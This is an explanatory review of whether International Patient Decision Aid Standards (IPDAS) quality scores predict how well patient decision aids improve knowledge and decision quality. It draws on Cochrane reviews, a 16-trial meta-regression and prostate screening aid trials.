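# Do IPDAS Checklist Scores Predict Whether Patient Decision Aids Work?

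## What IPDAS scores measure and what decision aids are meant to achieve

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and web tools that help people choose between reasonable medical options. A woman with early breast cancer, for example, can often choose between mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and breast-conserving surgery, which removes the tumour with some surrounding tissue and is usually followed by radiotherapy. Survival is similar after the two operations, so the choice depends on how much each woman values keeping her breast, avoiding weeks of radiotherapy and lowering the chance that the cancer returns in the same breast. A decision aid describes both operations, gives the chances of their main outcomes and helps her work out which differences matter most to her. It prepares her to talk with her surgeon but does not replace that conversation or recommend either operation.

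The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) are the usual criteria for judging patient decision aids. IPDAS is also the name of the collaboration of researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers that maintains them. Raters can use the criteria to score an aid, and the score would be most useful if it predicted how well the aid helps the people who use it. Whether it does depends on what the score includes and which results count as success.

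### How the criteria arose

Academic groups had developed about 15 decision aids by 1999. *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids* (Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues, 2006) reports that more than 500 existed by 2006 and that their quality varied, with some citing no evidence and others presenting the options in a biased way. The IPDAS Collaboration formed at a conference in Swansea in 2003 to agree on standards. Trials had already shown that decision aids improved patients' knowledge on average, but researchers knew little about which components were responsible. The collaboration therefore chose a Delphi process, in which panel members rate statements separately, see a summary of everyone's ratings and then rate the statements again.

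Twelve expert groups each wrote an evidence report on one quality domain, and the organisers drafted 80 criteria from these reports. They invited 212 people to rate the importance of each criterion from 1 to 9. In the first round 122 people took part, of whom 77 were researchers and the rest were patients, practitioners and policy makers; 104 completed the second round. Elwyn and colleagues then calculated a median that gave the four groups equal weight, and they kept a criterion if this median was 7 or higher and the panel was not sharply divided. The organisers had added three criteria after the first round, and 74 of the resulting 83 met both conditions.

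The *IPDAS Voting Document*, the ballot edited by O'Connor, Elwyn and Stacey (2005), gave raters a short account of how each domain might affect decisions and what studies had found. Some domains had directly relevant studies. For example, three studies compared aids that gave probabilities with aids that did not, and 63 to 72% of patients had realistic expectations with the probabilities, against 43 to 46% without them. In other domains, it reported no comparisons of different ways to develop an aid, of aids with and without patient stories, or of how readability affects the quality of decisions.

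The results by domain only loosely fit Elwyn and colleagues' conclusion that the panel gave its highest ratings where evidence existed. The panel kept all nine criteria on the development process but only two of the five on patient stories, although neither domain had comparative studies. It also kept all five on conflicts of interest, although nobody had studied whether funding affects the content of decision aids (there was strong evidence of such bias in medical publishing). The panel had good reasons for some of these choices that were unrelated to trial results. For example, patients have a right to know who paid for a decision aid, even if the disclosure never changes what they learn from it.

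The criteria are thus agreed opinion, informed by evidence where it existed. A group that wanted to predict effectiveness would instead have scored many aids with known trial results, kept the items that separated the more effective aids from the less effective ones, and checked those items on a new set of trials. Few trials were available in 2005, and the review that informed the ballot covered 34.

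### The versions and how raters score an aid

The 12 original domains cover the development process, information about options, probabilities, values, patient stories, guidance or coaching, conflicts of interest, delivery on the internet, balance, plain language, scientific evidence and effectiveness. The IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS 2005* (2005), the users' version, turns the criteria into tick boxes. Some criteria apply only to websites, to screening tests or to aids that contain stories, so two aids with the same number of ticks may have been judged on different numbers of criteria.

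To get a score that allowed comparison, Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies*, turned the checklist into a rating instrument, IPDASi. It has 47 items in 10 dimensions. Nine of the items concern tests and screening, which leaves 38 items in nine dimensions for an aid about treatment. Four of these, slightly shortened, give an idea of the range:

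- The aid shows the negative and positive features of the options in equal detail.
- The user can compare the probabilities of outcomes across options, with the same denominator and time period.
- The aid asks patients to think about which features of the options matter most to them.
- The aid, or a document that accompanies it, gives information about the policy for updating it.

The rater gives each item a 4 if the aid addresses the issue clearly and comprehensively, a 3 if there is room for improvement, a 2 if the aid does not address it clearly, and a 1 if the aid does not address it at all. An aid on breast surgery would score high on the second item if it reported how many women in 100 had a recurrence within ten years of each operation. It would score low if it gave a five-year figure for one operation and a ten-year figure for the other, even if both figures were accurate.

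IPDASi rescales the marks so that 1 becomes 0 and 4 becomes 100. The main score is the mean of the dimension means, so every dimension has equal weight, however many items it contains. As a result, some items affect the total much more than others. The plain-language dimension has a single item, which is whether the developers report a readability level. For a treatment aid, a change from the lowest to the highest mark on this item raises the total by 100/9, or about 11 points. The probabilities dimension has eight items, so the same change on the item about event rates (the number of people in a group to whom something happens) raises the total by 100/72, or 1.4 points. Elwyn and colleagues chose equal weights by agreement. They also calculated an unweighted mean, in which each of the 38 items is worth 2.6 points.

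Several IPDAS items concern the records behind an aid more than the text that a patient reads. Developers can raise a leaflet's score by publishing an update policy, a readability level and their own qualifications, without changing what the leaflet tells patients about their options. Publishing these details is sensible, but it is unlikely to improve patients' answers to a knowledge test.

A more serious problem with testing the score against trial results is that the score already includes some of them. Two IPDASi items require evidence that the aid improves patients' knowledge and that it improves the match between what matters to informed patients and the option they choose. These items make up one dimension, which accounts for a ninth of the total score for a treatment aid. A successful trial therefore raises an aid's score. This creates part of any correlation between total scores and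 trial results, so a fair test has to leave these two items out.

Both items also appear in the short form, which Elwyn and colleagues published in the same paper. The developers drew its 19 items, three of which apply only to tests, from the criteria that received the highest possible importance rating in the 2006 process. Short-form scores correlated at 0.87 with full scores, partly because every short-form item is also in the full instrument. Researchers do not always report short-form scores on the same scale. Elwyn and colleagues used a mean on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas *What information is used in treatment decision aids*, a review that rated ten aids, gives the number of items each aid met, which ranged from 9 to 16.

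Version 4.0 has a different purpose, which is to set a minimum. In *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids*, Joseph-Williams and colleagues describe another two-round vote, with 101 people in the first round and 87 in the second, that reduced the 47 items to 44 and sorted them into three categories:

| Category | Criteria | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | 6 | Without these the material does not count as a decision aid |
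| Certification | 10, of which 4 apply only to tests | Without these there is a high risk of harmful bias |
| Quality | 28 | These strengthen an aid, but their absence carries no high risk of harmful bias |

Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (2013) explain in *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* that an aid must score at least 3 on every certification criterion to pass. The quality criteria have no threshold.

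*Minimum standards for the certification of patient decision support interventions* (Durand, Witt and colleagues, 2015) lists funding source, citations, publication date and update policy as certification criteria, along with equal detail for positive and negative features and some indication of how uncertain the probabilities are. Its quality criteria include event rates, a common denominator, a common time period and an exercise in which patients consider what matters most to them. An aid can therefore be certified without the features that seem most likely to help patients understand the odds or match their choice to their values. The full list omits one IPDASi item, on presenting probabilities in a balanced way to limit framing effects.

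"An IPDAS score" can thus mean a count of ticks, a weighted or unweighted mean, a short-form total or a pass. All of these depend on the raters, who do not always agree. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) revised the criteria in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*. However, the Ottawa Patient Decision Aids Group's *IPDAS Versions & Use* still lists the three earlier sets, and published trials and reviews rely on them.

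### What trials measure

A decision aid is supposed to leave patients better informed and help them choose according to what they care about. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, by a team led by Karen Sepucha and Richard Thomson, distinguishes the quality of the decision-making process from the quality of the decision. Process quality includes whether patients feel informed and take part as they wish. Decision quality consists of knowledge, realistic expectations and a choice that matches the patient's values. Of the 86 trials the team examined, 76 measured at least one of these things.

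Knowledge is the simplest to measure. Patients answer factual questions about their condition and the options, and researchers convert the number of correct answers to a scale from 0 to 100. To measure accurate risk perception, researchers ask patients to estimate the chance of particular outcomes, such as how many women in 100 will have a recurrence, and count the patients whose estimates are close enough to the evidence. A patient can do well on the first measure and badly on the second if, for example, she knows that radiotherapy has side effects but has little idea how common they are.

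Values-choice congruence is agreement between what a patient says matters most and the option she chooses. Researchers typically ask patients to rate the importance of features of the options, or their attitude to an option, and then use a rule or a statistical model to decide whether the choice fits. For example, if a woman says keeping her breast matters most and chooses breast-conserving surgery, her choice would count as congruent. The result depends on which features the questionnaire includes and the cutoff researchers use, so two trials can both report congruence but measure rather different things. Many researchers also require adequate knowledge, since a choice can fit a patient's stated values but rest on a mistake about what the option involves.

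Patients report the remaining outcomes themselves. Decisional conflict is uncertainty about the choice, including feeling uninformed or unclear about one's values. It is usually measured with the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean less conflict. Patients can feel well informed without being so, which is a reason to read this outcome alongside the knowledge score. For participation, patients state whether they, the clinician or both together made the decision. Regret is measured with a later questionnaire on whether patients would make the same choice again, and lower scores mean less regret.

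Trials often also record which option patients choose, but a change in choices does not by itself show that a decision aid worked. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual on clot-dissolving treatment that puts the benefits on the front pages and the risks and costs at the end. The evaluation measured how many patients agreed to the treatment and how many received it within an hour. A higher agreement rate might mean that people understood the treatment better or that the order of the pages persuaded them, and the rate alone cannot show which.

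The largest summary of trial results is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 209 randomised trials that compared decision aids with usual care, involving 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. In the table, a mean difference is in points on a 100-point scale, and a relative risk is the proportion of people with the outcome in the decision-aid group divided by the proportion in the usual-care group.

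| Outcome | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mean difference 11.90 (10.60 to 13.19) | 107 |
| Accurate risk perception | Relative risk 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 |
| Values-choice congruence | Relative risk 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 |
| Decisional conflict: feeling uninformed | Mean difference −10.02 (−12.31 to −7.74) | 58 |
| Decisional conflict: unclear about values | Mean difference −7.86 (−9.69 to −6.02) | 55 |
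| Passive role (the clinician decided) | Relative risk 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 |
| Regret | Mean difference −1.23 (−3.05 to 0.59) | 22 |

If 30 of 100 patients in usual care judged a risk correctly, a relative risk of 1.94 would mean that about 58 of 100 would do so with a decision aid. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence high for every outcome in the table except congruence, where they rated it moderate. Congruence is arguably the outcome closest to the purpose of a decision aid, but only about a tenth of the trials contributed to its estimate.

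### Why good averages leave the question open

These results are good evidence that decision aids help. They are no evidence that aids with higher IPDAS scores help more, because the average compares people who had an aid with people who did not. A simple model makes the gap visible. Suppose that the gain in knowledge in each trial follows

gain = a + b × score + other differences between trials,

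where the score is the aid's IPDASi total and b is the extra gain for each additional point. Suppose also that the average score is 50 and that the other differences cancel out. An average gain of 11.9 is then what one would see if b were zero and every aid added 11.9 points. It is also what one would see if b were 0.3 and a were −3.1, so that an aid with a score of 70 added about 18 points and one with a score of 30 added about 6. With b at −0.1 and a at 16.9, the better-scoring aids would do worse, and the average would still be 11.9. A narrow confidence interval around the average does not help, since it limits the error in the average and leaves b free. The Cochrane reviewers did compare older trials with newer ones and found effects in the same direction, but that is a comparison by date.

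The question about b concerns predictive validity, the degree to which a score forecasts the result it is meant to represent. This is separate from whether the criteria are reasonable and whether raters apply them consistently. When Volk and colleagues called IPDASi "valid and reliable" in 2013, the validation study behind the phrase had measured agreement between raters, correlations among dimensions and the spread of scores across 30 aids, but nothing in patients. Elwyn and colleagues had acknowledged this in 2009 and proposed testing whether aids with low scores on the probabilities dimension go with poor knowledge of probabilities among patients in controlled trials. This test pairs one part of the score with the outcome it is most likely to affect. A total score could fail to predict any outcome even if one dimension predicted one well, and the reverse is also possible.

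One way to look for predictive validity is to score the aid in each trial and use meta-regression, which treats each trial as one data point, to see whether higher scores go with larger effects. This method can cover many aids and decisions, but the scores are not assigned at random. Trials differ in their patients, their questionnaires and what the control group received, which in the Cochrane review ranged from nothing to a summary of a clinical guideline. They also differ in how much patients know without an aid. In the studies that O'Connor and colleagues summarised for the 2005 panel, patients who had standard care answered between 31% and 67% of the knowledge questions correctly, and a group at 67% has much less room to improve. Any of these differences could hide a real link between score and effect, or produce a false one. Reviews also admit only materials that meet a basic definition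 of a decision aid. This excludes the weakest materials, and a link is harder to detect among aids that are similar.

Comparing aids within a trial avoids much of this. If researchers randomly assign patients facing the same decision to a higher-scoring or a lower-scoring aid, both groups answer the same questions, and any difference beyond chance comes from the aids. But such a trial tests one pair of aids, which may differ in length, format and style as well as in the criteria they meet. Researchers would need a number of these trials, on different decisions, to learn much about the score in general.

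Experiments that add one element to an otherwise identical aid show cause and effect most clearly. The three studies comparing aids with and without probabilities did this, and adding probabilities increased realistic expectations by roughly 20 percentage points. This strongly supports that part of the instrument. It does not validate the total score, because probabilities are only one of nine or ten dimensions and the readability item can outweigh any single item about probabilities.

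With any of these designs, failing to find a link between scores and outcomes does not by itself show that there is none. A meta-regression of a few trials may estimate b at close to zero with an interval wide enough to include a large benefit from higher scores. To show that the score does not predict the outcome, the interval would have to be narrow enough to exclude any benefit that a patient or a hospital would care about.

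## Seventeen trials of whether patients know the odds

Four years after Elwyn and colleagues proposed comparing scores on the probabilities dimension with patients' knowledge of probabilities, a Canadian team did so in *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge* (Gentles, Stacey and colleagues, 2013). The team analysed 17 randomised trials and had scores for the aids in 16. Aids with higher scores had larger effects on this knowledge on average, but most of that link disappeared when the team accounted for how much patients knew without an aid. Sixteen trials are too few to tell whether the rest of the link is real.

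### The trials and the scores

The team started from the 86 trials in the 2011 edition of the Cochrane review. They kept a trial if the decision aid gave patients the probabilities of outcomes, the control group received no such probabilities, and the researchers afterwards tested both groups on them. Fourteen trials had published suitable results, and the team obtained unpublished data for three more by writing to the researchers. Every aid in the analysis therefore gave probabilities, so the analysis compares better and worse ways of presenting them. That difference is harder to detect than the difference between aids that give probabilities and aids that don't.

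The outcome was the share of patients who answered questions about the probabilities correctly. For the eight trials that asked several questions, the team averaged the shares.

The score came from the eight items in the probabilities dimension of IPDASi. These cover, for example, whether the aid states event rates and a time period, lets patients compare the options, reports how uncertain the figures are, shows them in more than one way, and presents them in a balanced way to limit framing effects. Two trained raters marked each aid on the usual scale from 1 to 4, and the team rescaled the sum of the marks to run from 0% to 100%. An aid with a 2 on every item, meaning that it addresses none of them clearly, gets 33%, which was the lowest score in the set. The highest was 100%. The raters could not obtain the full aid from one trial, on prenatal genetic testing, so the analysis of scores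 covers 16 trials.

This design avoids the circularity that affects the total IPDASi score, because none of the eight items depends on trial results. But the analysis covers only a ninth of the total score for a treatment aid. Even a strong link here would not show whether the items on values, funding or development predict anything.

### How the analysis works

The pooled relative risk was 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 2.16), so patients who used an aid were on average 1.8 times as likely to know the probabilities. All 17 trials favoured the aid, with relative risks from 1.12 to 5.28. The team wanted to explain this variation, and estimated that 87% of it was not due to chance differences between samples of patients. This percentage, called I², is the usual measure of heterogeneity.

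Relative risks are awkward for this purpose because the control group's result limits how large they can be. In a trial of an aid for dental patients, 77% of the control group knew the probabilities. Even if everyone who used the aid had answered correctly, the relative risk would have been 100/77, or 1.3. In a trial where 10% of the control group knew them, the relative risk could have reached 10.

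The odds ratio has no such ceiling. The odds of knowing the probabilities are the share of patients who know them divided by the share who do not. In a trial of an aid for breast cancer surgery, 58% of the control group knew the probabilities, so their odds were 58/42, or 1.38. The odds ratio was 2.52, so the odds in the decision-aid group were about 3.5, which means about 78% of that group knew the probabilities.

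The team used the natural logarithm of the odds ratio because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. Doubling the odds gives a log odds ratio of 0.69, halving them gives −0.69, and no effect gives 0. Heterogeneity was also lower on this scale, at 71%.

The meta-regression takes the same form as the earlier model of gain and score, with the log odds ratio as the gain:

log odds ratio = a + b × score + error.

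Each trial has a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where v is the uncertainty in that trial's result and τ² is the estimated variation in true effects between trials. Larger trials have a smaller v and so get more weight, but adding τ² keeps one very large trial from dominating the line.

### The link between score and effect

The fitted slope, b, was 0.013 per percentage point of score (P = 0.037), with an intercept of 0.253. If score and effect were unrelated, a slope at least this far from zero would occur in about 4% of such analyses. The line accounted for 28% of the variation in log odds ratios (R² = 0.28).

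A slope of 0.013 is large in practice. At the lowest score, 33%, the line gives a log odds ratio of 0.253 + 0.013 × 33, or about 0.68, which is an odds ratio of 2.0. At the highest, 100%, it gives 1.55, which is an odds ratio of 4.7. If 30% of patients know the probabilities without an aid, the line predicts that about 46% would know them with an aid at the lowest score and about 67% with one at the highest. That difference of 21 percentage points would be a strong reason for a hospital to look at the scores.

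The slope is very uncertain, though. The odds ratio at the top of the line is 2.4 times the one at the bottom, but the 95% interval for that multiple, calculated from the published slope and P value, runs from barely above 1 to more than 5. The score was also one of three possible explanations the team tested for the heterogeneity. A common correction for three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the score's P value would not meet it.

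The line fits the individual trials loosely. Gentles and colleagues published the figures below for the 16 scored trials, arranged here by score. Baseline knowledge is the share of the control group who knew the probabilities.

| Decision | Score | Baseline knowledge | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing for breast cancer risk | 33% | 66% | 1.46 |
| Dental treatment | 33% | 77% | 2.86 |
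| Breast cancer surgery | 38% | 58% | 2.52 |
| Bowel cancer screening | 46% | 54% | 2.08 |
| Prostate cancer screening | 54% | 10% | 10.26 |
| Chemotherapy for breast cancer | 58% | 37% | 2.29 |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 63% | 30% | 1.64 |
| Donating one's own blood before heart surgery | 67% | 8% | 4.88 |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 75% | 43% | 2.32 |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 75% | 46% | 2.91 |
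| Prostate cancer screening | 83% | 47% | 2.45 |
| Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation | 88% | 16% | 3.06 |
| Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation | 88% | 24% | 6.32 |
| Lung transplantation in cystic fibrosis | 92% | 29% | 4.67 |
| Breast screening at age 70 | 96% | 22% | 4.71 |
| Statins for people with diabetes | 100% | 18% | 6.94 |

The two prostate cancer screening trials concern the same decision, and both gave their control groups general information that left out outcomes. The line predicts an odds ratio of 2.6 for the aid that scored 54% and 3.8 for the aid that scored 83%, but the actual odds ratios were 10.26 and 2.45. The lower-scoring aid raised the share of men who knew the probabilities from about 10% to just over 50%, and the higher-scoring aid raised it from 47% to about 68%.

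A regression describes a tendency across trials, so two outcomes far from the line do not refute it. But someone who chose between these two aids by their probabilities scores would have picked the one with the smaller measured effect.

### The same aid in two trials

Two aids appear twice in the table, so the 16 trials tested 14 aids. The two trials at 75% used the same aid on hormone replacement therapy, and the two at 88% used the same aid on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. The score can't explain any difference in effect between two trials of the same aid.

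For hormone replacement therapy the odds ratios were fairly close, at 2.32 and 2.91. For atrial fibrillation they were 3.06 and 6.32, a roughly twofold difference, nearly as large as the line predicts between the worst-scoring and best-scoring aids in the whole set. About 37% of patients who used the aid in one of these trials knew the probabilities afterwards, compared with 67% in the other.

Some of this gap may be due to chance. The trial with the smaller effect also had a high risk of bias from missing outcome data, and it randomised clusters of patients. The pair gives a rough idea of how much the measured effect of a single aid can vary between trials, and no score of the aid alone could predict this variation.

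### Baseline knowledge

Gentles and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on baseline knowledge, and the fit was much closer (P = 0.001, R² = 0.52). Aids had larger effects in trials where fewer patients in the control group knew the probabilities.

For this analysis the team expressed baseline knowledge as log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds described above. The log odds are 0 when half the control group knows the probabilities, negative when fewer do and positive when more do. The fitted line had a slope of −0.436. It predicts odds ratios of 6.0 and 2.5 for the two prostate screening trials. The first is still well below the actual 10.26, but the second is almost exactly right, and the line puts the trials in the correct order.

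Part of such a relationship can be an artefact, because the control group's result is used to calculate both baseline knowledge and the odds ratio. If a control group does badly by chance, the trial will show both low baseline knowledge and a large odds ratio. Chance errors in baseline knowledge can also flatten the slope, as errors in a predictor usually do. The team used a method that corrects for both problems, and the slope became slightly steeper, at −0.466. They also cite an analysis of 115 meta-analyses, only 14% of which showed a link between the control group's result and the effect after a correction for the first problem. Such a link is therefore far from automatic, although it is easier to detect in a set like this one, which has many trials and a wide range of baseline knowledge (8% to 77%).

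When 10% of patients know the probabilities without an aid, the corrected line predicts that an aid would raise the share to 43%, an odds ratio of about 6.7. When 70% already know them, it predicts a rise to 79%, an odds ratio of about 1.6.

Baseline knowledge depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the patients. A question that asks whether a stroke is "likely" or "unlikely" is easier to guess than one that asks patients to choose between 2, 4, 8 and 16 in 100. The team point out that trials differ in how many answers they offer, whether patients can say they are unsure and how narrow the ranges are. They could not examine the effect of these differences because descriptions of the questions were unavailable for most trials. Baseline knowledge was 10% in one of the two prostate screening trials and 47% in the other, which may reflect differences in the men, the questions or both.

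### Separating the score from baseline knowledge

Baseline knowledge confounds the link between IPDAS scores and the aids' effects because it was related to both. In the four trials with the lowest-scoring aids, between 54% and 77% of the control group knew the probabilities, compared with between 16% and 29% in the five trials with the highest-scoring aids. The high-scoring aids had larger effects, but patients in those trials had more to learn from any aid.

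The aids cannot have caused the difference in baseline knowledge, because the control groups never saw them. The difference may be a coincidence of which decisions had good aids. It may also arise because a team that takes care to give exact probabilities, with a time period and a denominator, also writes questions that demand exact answers, which few people could give without the aid.

The usual remedy is to put both factors into one regression. The slope for the score then describes how effects vary with the score among trials with the same baseline knowledge. When Gentles and colleagues did this, the P value for the score rose from 0.037 to 0.561, while baseline knowledge remained significant (P = 0.018). The R² was 0.54, hardly more than the 0.52 for baseline knowledge alone in all 17 trials.

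Grouping the trials by baseline knowledge shows why the regression has so little to work with:

- Where baseline knowledge was 54% to 77%, all four aids scored between 33% and 46%, so there were no high-scoring aids to compare them with.
- Where it was 43% to 47%, the three trials had scores of 75%, 75% and 83%, which are nearly the same.
- Where it was 29% to 37%, the aid at 92% had an odds ratio of 4.67, and the aids at 58% and 63% had odds ratios of 2.29 and 1.64. This fits the idea that the score predicts the effect.
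- Where it was 8% to 24%, the six aids scored from 54% to 100%, and the one with the lowest score had the largest effect. This does not fit the idea.

The correlations below measure the overlap. They are a simple recalculation from the published trial figures and do not appear in the paper. They give all 16 trials equal weight, whereas Gentles and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise ones. "Effect" means the log odds ratio, and baseline knowledge is in log odds.

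| Comparison | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score and baseline knowledge | −0.59 | −0.84 to −0.13 |
| Score and effect | 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.79 |
| Score and effect, with baseline knowledge held constant | 0.13 | −0.41 to 0.60 |

The last row is a partial correlation. It starts from the correlation between score and effect and removes what one would expect from baseline knowledge alone. Baseline knowledge correlates with the score at −0.59 and with the effect at −0.71, so by itself it would produce a correlation between score and effect of (−0.59) × (−0.71), or about 0.42. That leaves 0.07 of the original 0.49. Dividing by the variation that baseline knowledge does not account for gives the partial correlation:

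(0.49 − 0.42) / √[(1 − 0.59²) × (1 − 0.71²)] ≈ 0.13.

The interval around 0.13 is very wide. An unweighted regression on the same 16 trials shows how wide it is in terms of what patients would gain. With baseline knowledge held constant, going from a score of 33% to 100% multiplies the odds ratio by about 1.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.7. At the bottom of this range, the best-scoring aids would have half the odds ratio of the worst-scoring ones, and at the top they would slightly exceed the multiple of 2.4 that the original line implied. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because these calculations treat the 16 trials as independent although two aids appear twice.

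The result also depends heavily on one trial. Without the 2003 prostate screening trial, which had an odds ratio of 10.26, the unweighted partial correlation between score and effect rises from 0.13 to 0.47 (−0.08 to 0.80), and the one between baseline knowledge and effect shrinks from −0.60 to −0.27. There is no good reason to leave that trial out. Its large effect doesn't justify excluding it, because choosing trials by their results can produce almost any answer. But a conclusion about which factor matters more should not depend on whether one trial is included.

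### Why the trials support two readings

Gentles and colleagues see their findings as tentative evidence that the probabilities dimension has predictive validity. They describe the first result as borderline, acknowledge that the score was no longer significant in the joint analysis, and say that an analysis with two predictors would need more trials. They still expect the link to be real because the items came from a review of research on how to communicate probabilities, and because the 2011 Cochrane review had found larger effects for aids that gave probabilities as numbers than for aids that described them in words.

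Both are good reasons to think that some of the features matter, but weaker reasons to trust the score, which gives its eight items equal weight. If numbers account for most of what patients learn, patients could learn equally well from two aids that both use numbers but differ by 40 points on the other items. The team did not test the items separately because, with so few trials, they would have risked finding a link by chance.

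A sceptic can explain the whole pattern without the score. Researchers may simply have tested the high-scoring aids on questions that few patients could answer unaided, where aids have larger effects. If so, the first regression reflected the difference in questions, and the joint analysis gave the result we would expect. The paper also does not report whether the raters knew the trial results when they scored the aids, and the result of the most obvious within-topic comparison, on prostate screening, was the opposite of what the scores would predict.

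The sceptical account also has a weakness, because the joint analysis would often find no significant link even if the score did predict the effect. If the true partial correlation were 0.5, which would be strong by the standards of this field, a standard power calculation gives 16 trials only about a 50% chance of reaching significance. An 80% chance would take about 30 trials, or more than 80 if the true correlation were 0.3. Random errors in the ratings would also weaken the observed link. The P value of 0.561 is therefore weak evidence against predictive validity.

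The probabilities score has not been shown to predict an aid's effect once baseline knowledge is taken into account, but a useful link remains possible. The analysis more strongly supports checking how much the control groups knew before comparing the results of two aids from separate trials, because a difference in that knowledge alone could account for a large gap between the results.

### Later analyses

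The 2024 Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, pooled 25 trials with 7,796 participants for the same outcome, which it calls accurate risk perception. Some of these trials might not meet the stricter criteria that Gentles and colleagues used, and even all 25 would be fewer than the 30 needed to detect a strong partial correlation reliably. Knowledge in general is a more promising outcome to test, with 107 trials, but someone would have to score the aids in those trials.

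A limited search found no later meta-regression of trial effects on IPDAS scores, for this outcome or any other, though it could have missed one. Some reviews have come close to doing one. For example, Cheng, Bansback and colleagues (2023), in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, pooled the results of 58 trials and rated the aids on the 16 items of the IPDASi short form that apply to treatment. They planned to test five possible explanations for differences between trials, but the short-form score was not among them. The five were the type of surgery, whether the aid used outcomes reported by patients, whether patients used it alone or with a clinician, whether it addressed their values, and whether it had a theoretical basis.

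The closest later work, *The Effect of Patient Decision Aid Attributes on Patient Outcomes* (Stacey, Carley and colleagues, 2025), examines separate features of decision aids. It is a network meta-analysis of 149 of the 209 trials in the Cochrane review. This method can compare two kinds of aid that no trial has compared directly, by using the results of each against a common alternative, such as usual care. For example, if aids with probabilities raise knowledge by 12 points over usual care and aids without them raise it by 8, the indirect estimate of the difference is 4 points.

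Several of the features they examined correspond to IPDAS criteria:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Aids without probabilities, against aids with them | Knowledge 3.86 points lower (95% credible interval 0.03 to 7.67 lower); no difference in other outcomes |
| Implicit against explicit methods of clarifying values | No difference in outcomes |
| Information presented in ways that reduce mental effort | No difference in outcomes |
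| Patients involved in development, against health professionals alone | Knowledge 6.56 points higher (1.10 to 12.03) |

(A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.) The other outcomes in the first row include accurate risk perception. Aids with probabilities should affect this outcome most, but surprisingly they showed no advantage on it, even though the three older experiments that the IPDAS panel considered found a clear gain. Those experiments are better evidence here because they directly compared aids with and without probabilities. Stacey and colleagues had no direct comparisons for any of the features, so their estimates have the same problem as the 16 scored trials, because aids with a given feature may have gone to different patients, who faced different decisions and questions.

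The result on patient involvement is the most interesting for IPDAS because it concerns how developers made an aid, which patients cannot see in the finished text. It gives some support to scoring the development process, which the panel kept in 2005 without any comparative studies. Involving patients might improve an aid directly, for example if they point out passages that others will misunderstand. It might also indicate a team with more time and money, which would do better work anyway. Patient involvement could help predict which aids work well in either case, but adding patients to a team would improve the aid only in the first.

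## Prostate cancer screening aids scored from 2 to 10

The 16 scored trials that Gentles and colleagues analysed covered 12 decisions, and differences between the decisions could have hidden a real effect of the score or created a false one. A set of trials on one decision avoids this problem. Riikonen, Guyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, reviewed 19 randomised trials with 12,781 men and scored the aids they could obtain. They did not test whether the scores explained the trial results. In a rough comparison based on their figures, higher-scoring aids tended to increase knowledge slightly more, but chance could easily account for this.

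The men in these trials were deciding whether to have a PSA test, which measures the blood level of a protein made by the prostate. A high level can be a sign of cancer, but many men with a high level don't have it, and some men with cancer have a normal level. Screening may slightly reduce deaths from prostate cancer. It also finds cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating them with surgery or radiotherapy can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction. Men who understand these benefits and harms still make different choices about testing.

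### What the scores covered

Riikonen and colleagues adapted ten criteria from version 3 of IPDASi for screening. An aid got one point for each criterion it met, with no partial credit, so these scores are not comparable with the 0 to 100 scores of the full instrument. Of the 12 aids the team obtained, three scored 9 or 10, four scored 5 to 7, and five scored 4 or less. The mean score was 5.6.

The aids did well on the purpose and consequences of screening and badly on the accuracy of the test:

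- All 12 stated the aim of screening.
- Eleven covered its effect on deaths, and ten covered the harms of the treatment that may follow.
- Four gave the probability of a true negative, which is a normal result in a man without cancer.
- Three gave the probability of a false negative, a normal result in a man who has cancer, or explained what happens after a normal result.
- Two gave the chance of finding prostate cancer with and without screening.

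The criteria on deaths and harms did little to distinguish between the aids because they were nearly the same as the requirements for inclusion. The team counted material as a decision aid only if it covered the risks of dying, of urinary or bowel symptoms and of erectile dysfunction. The criteria on test accuracy distinguished between the aids better. They matter to patients because a man could learn from most of these aids that screening may prevent a death and that treatment may leave him incontinent, and still believe that a normal result rules out cancer.

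Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm. Pathirana, Pickles and colleagues note in *Including Information on Overdiagnosis in Shared Decision Making* that studies of prostate screening aids had not examined whether the aids gave men the facts they need to understand this risk, such as how often overdiagnosis happens and how common harmless prostate cancers are.

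### Average effects

Within a month of using an aid, men scored 16.3 points higher on a 0-to-100 knowledge scale than men who had usual care (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 28.9, eight trials). In five other trials, which reported the percentage of correct answers, the gain was about 12 percentage points. After more than a month, the estimated gain was 5.5 points (interval −0.5 to 11.5), so it is unclear how much of the gain lasts.

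Decisional conflict was 4.2 points lower with an aid (1.3 to 7.1). The aids had no clear effect on whether men discussed screening with a doctor (relative risk 1.12, 0.90 to 1.39) or had the test (0.95, 0.88 to 1.03). Riikonen and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence moderate for decisional conflict and low for the other results.

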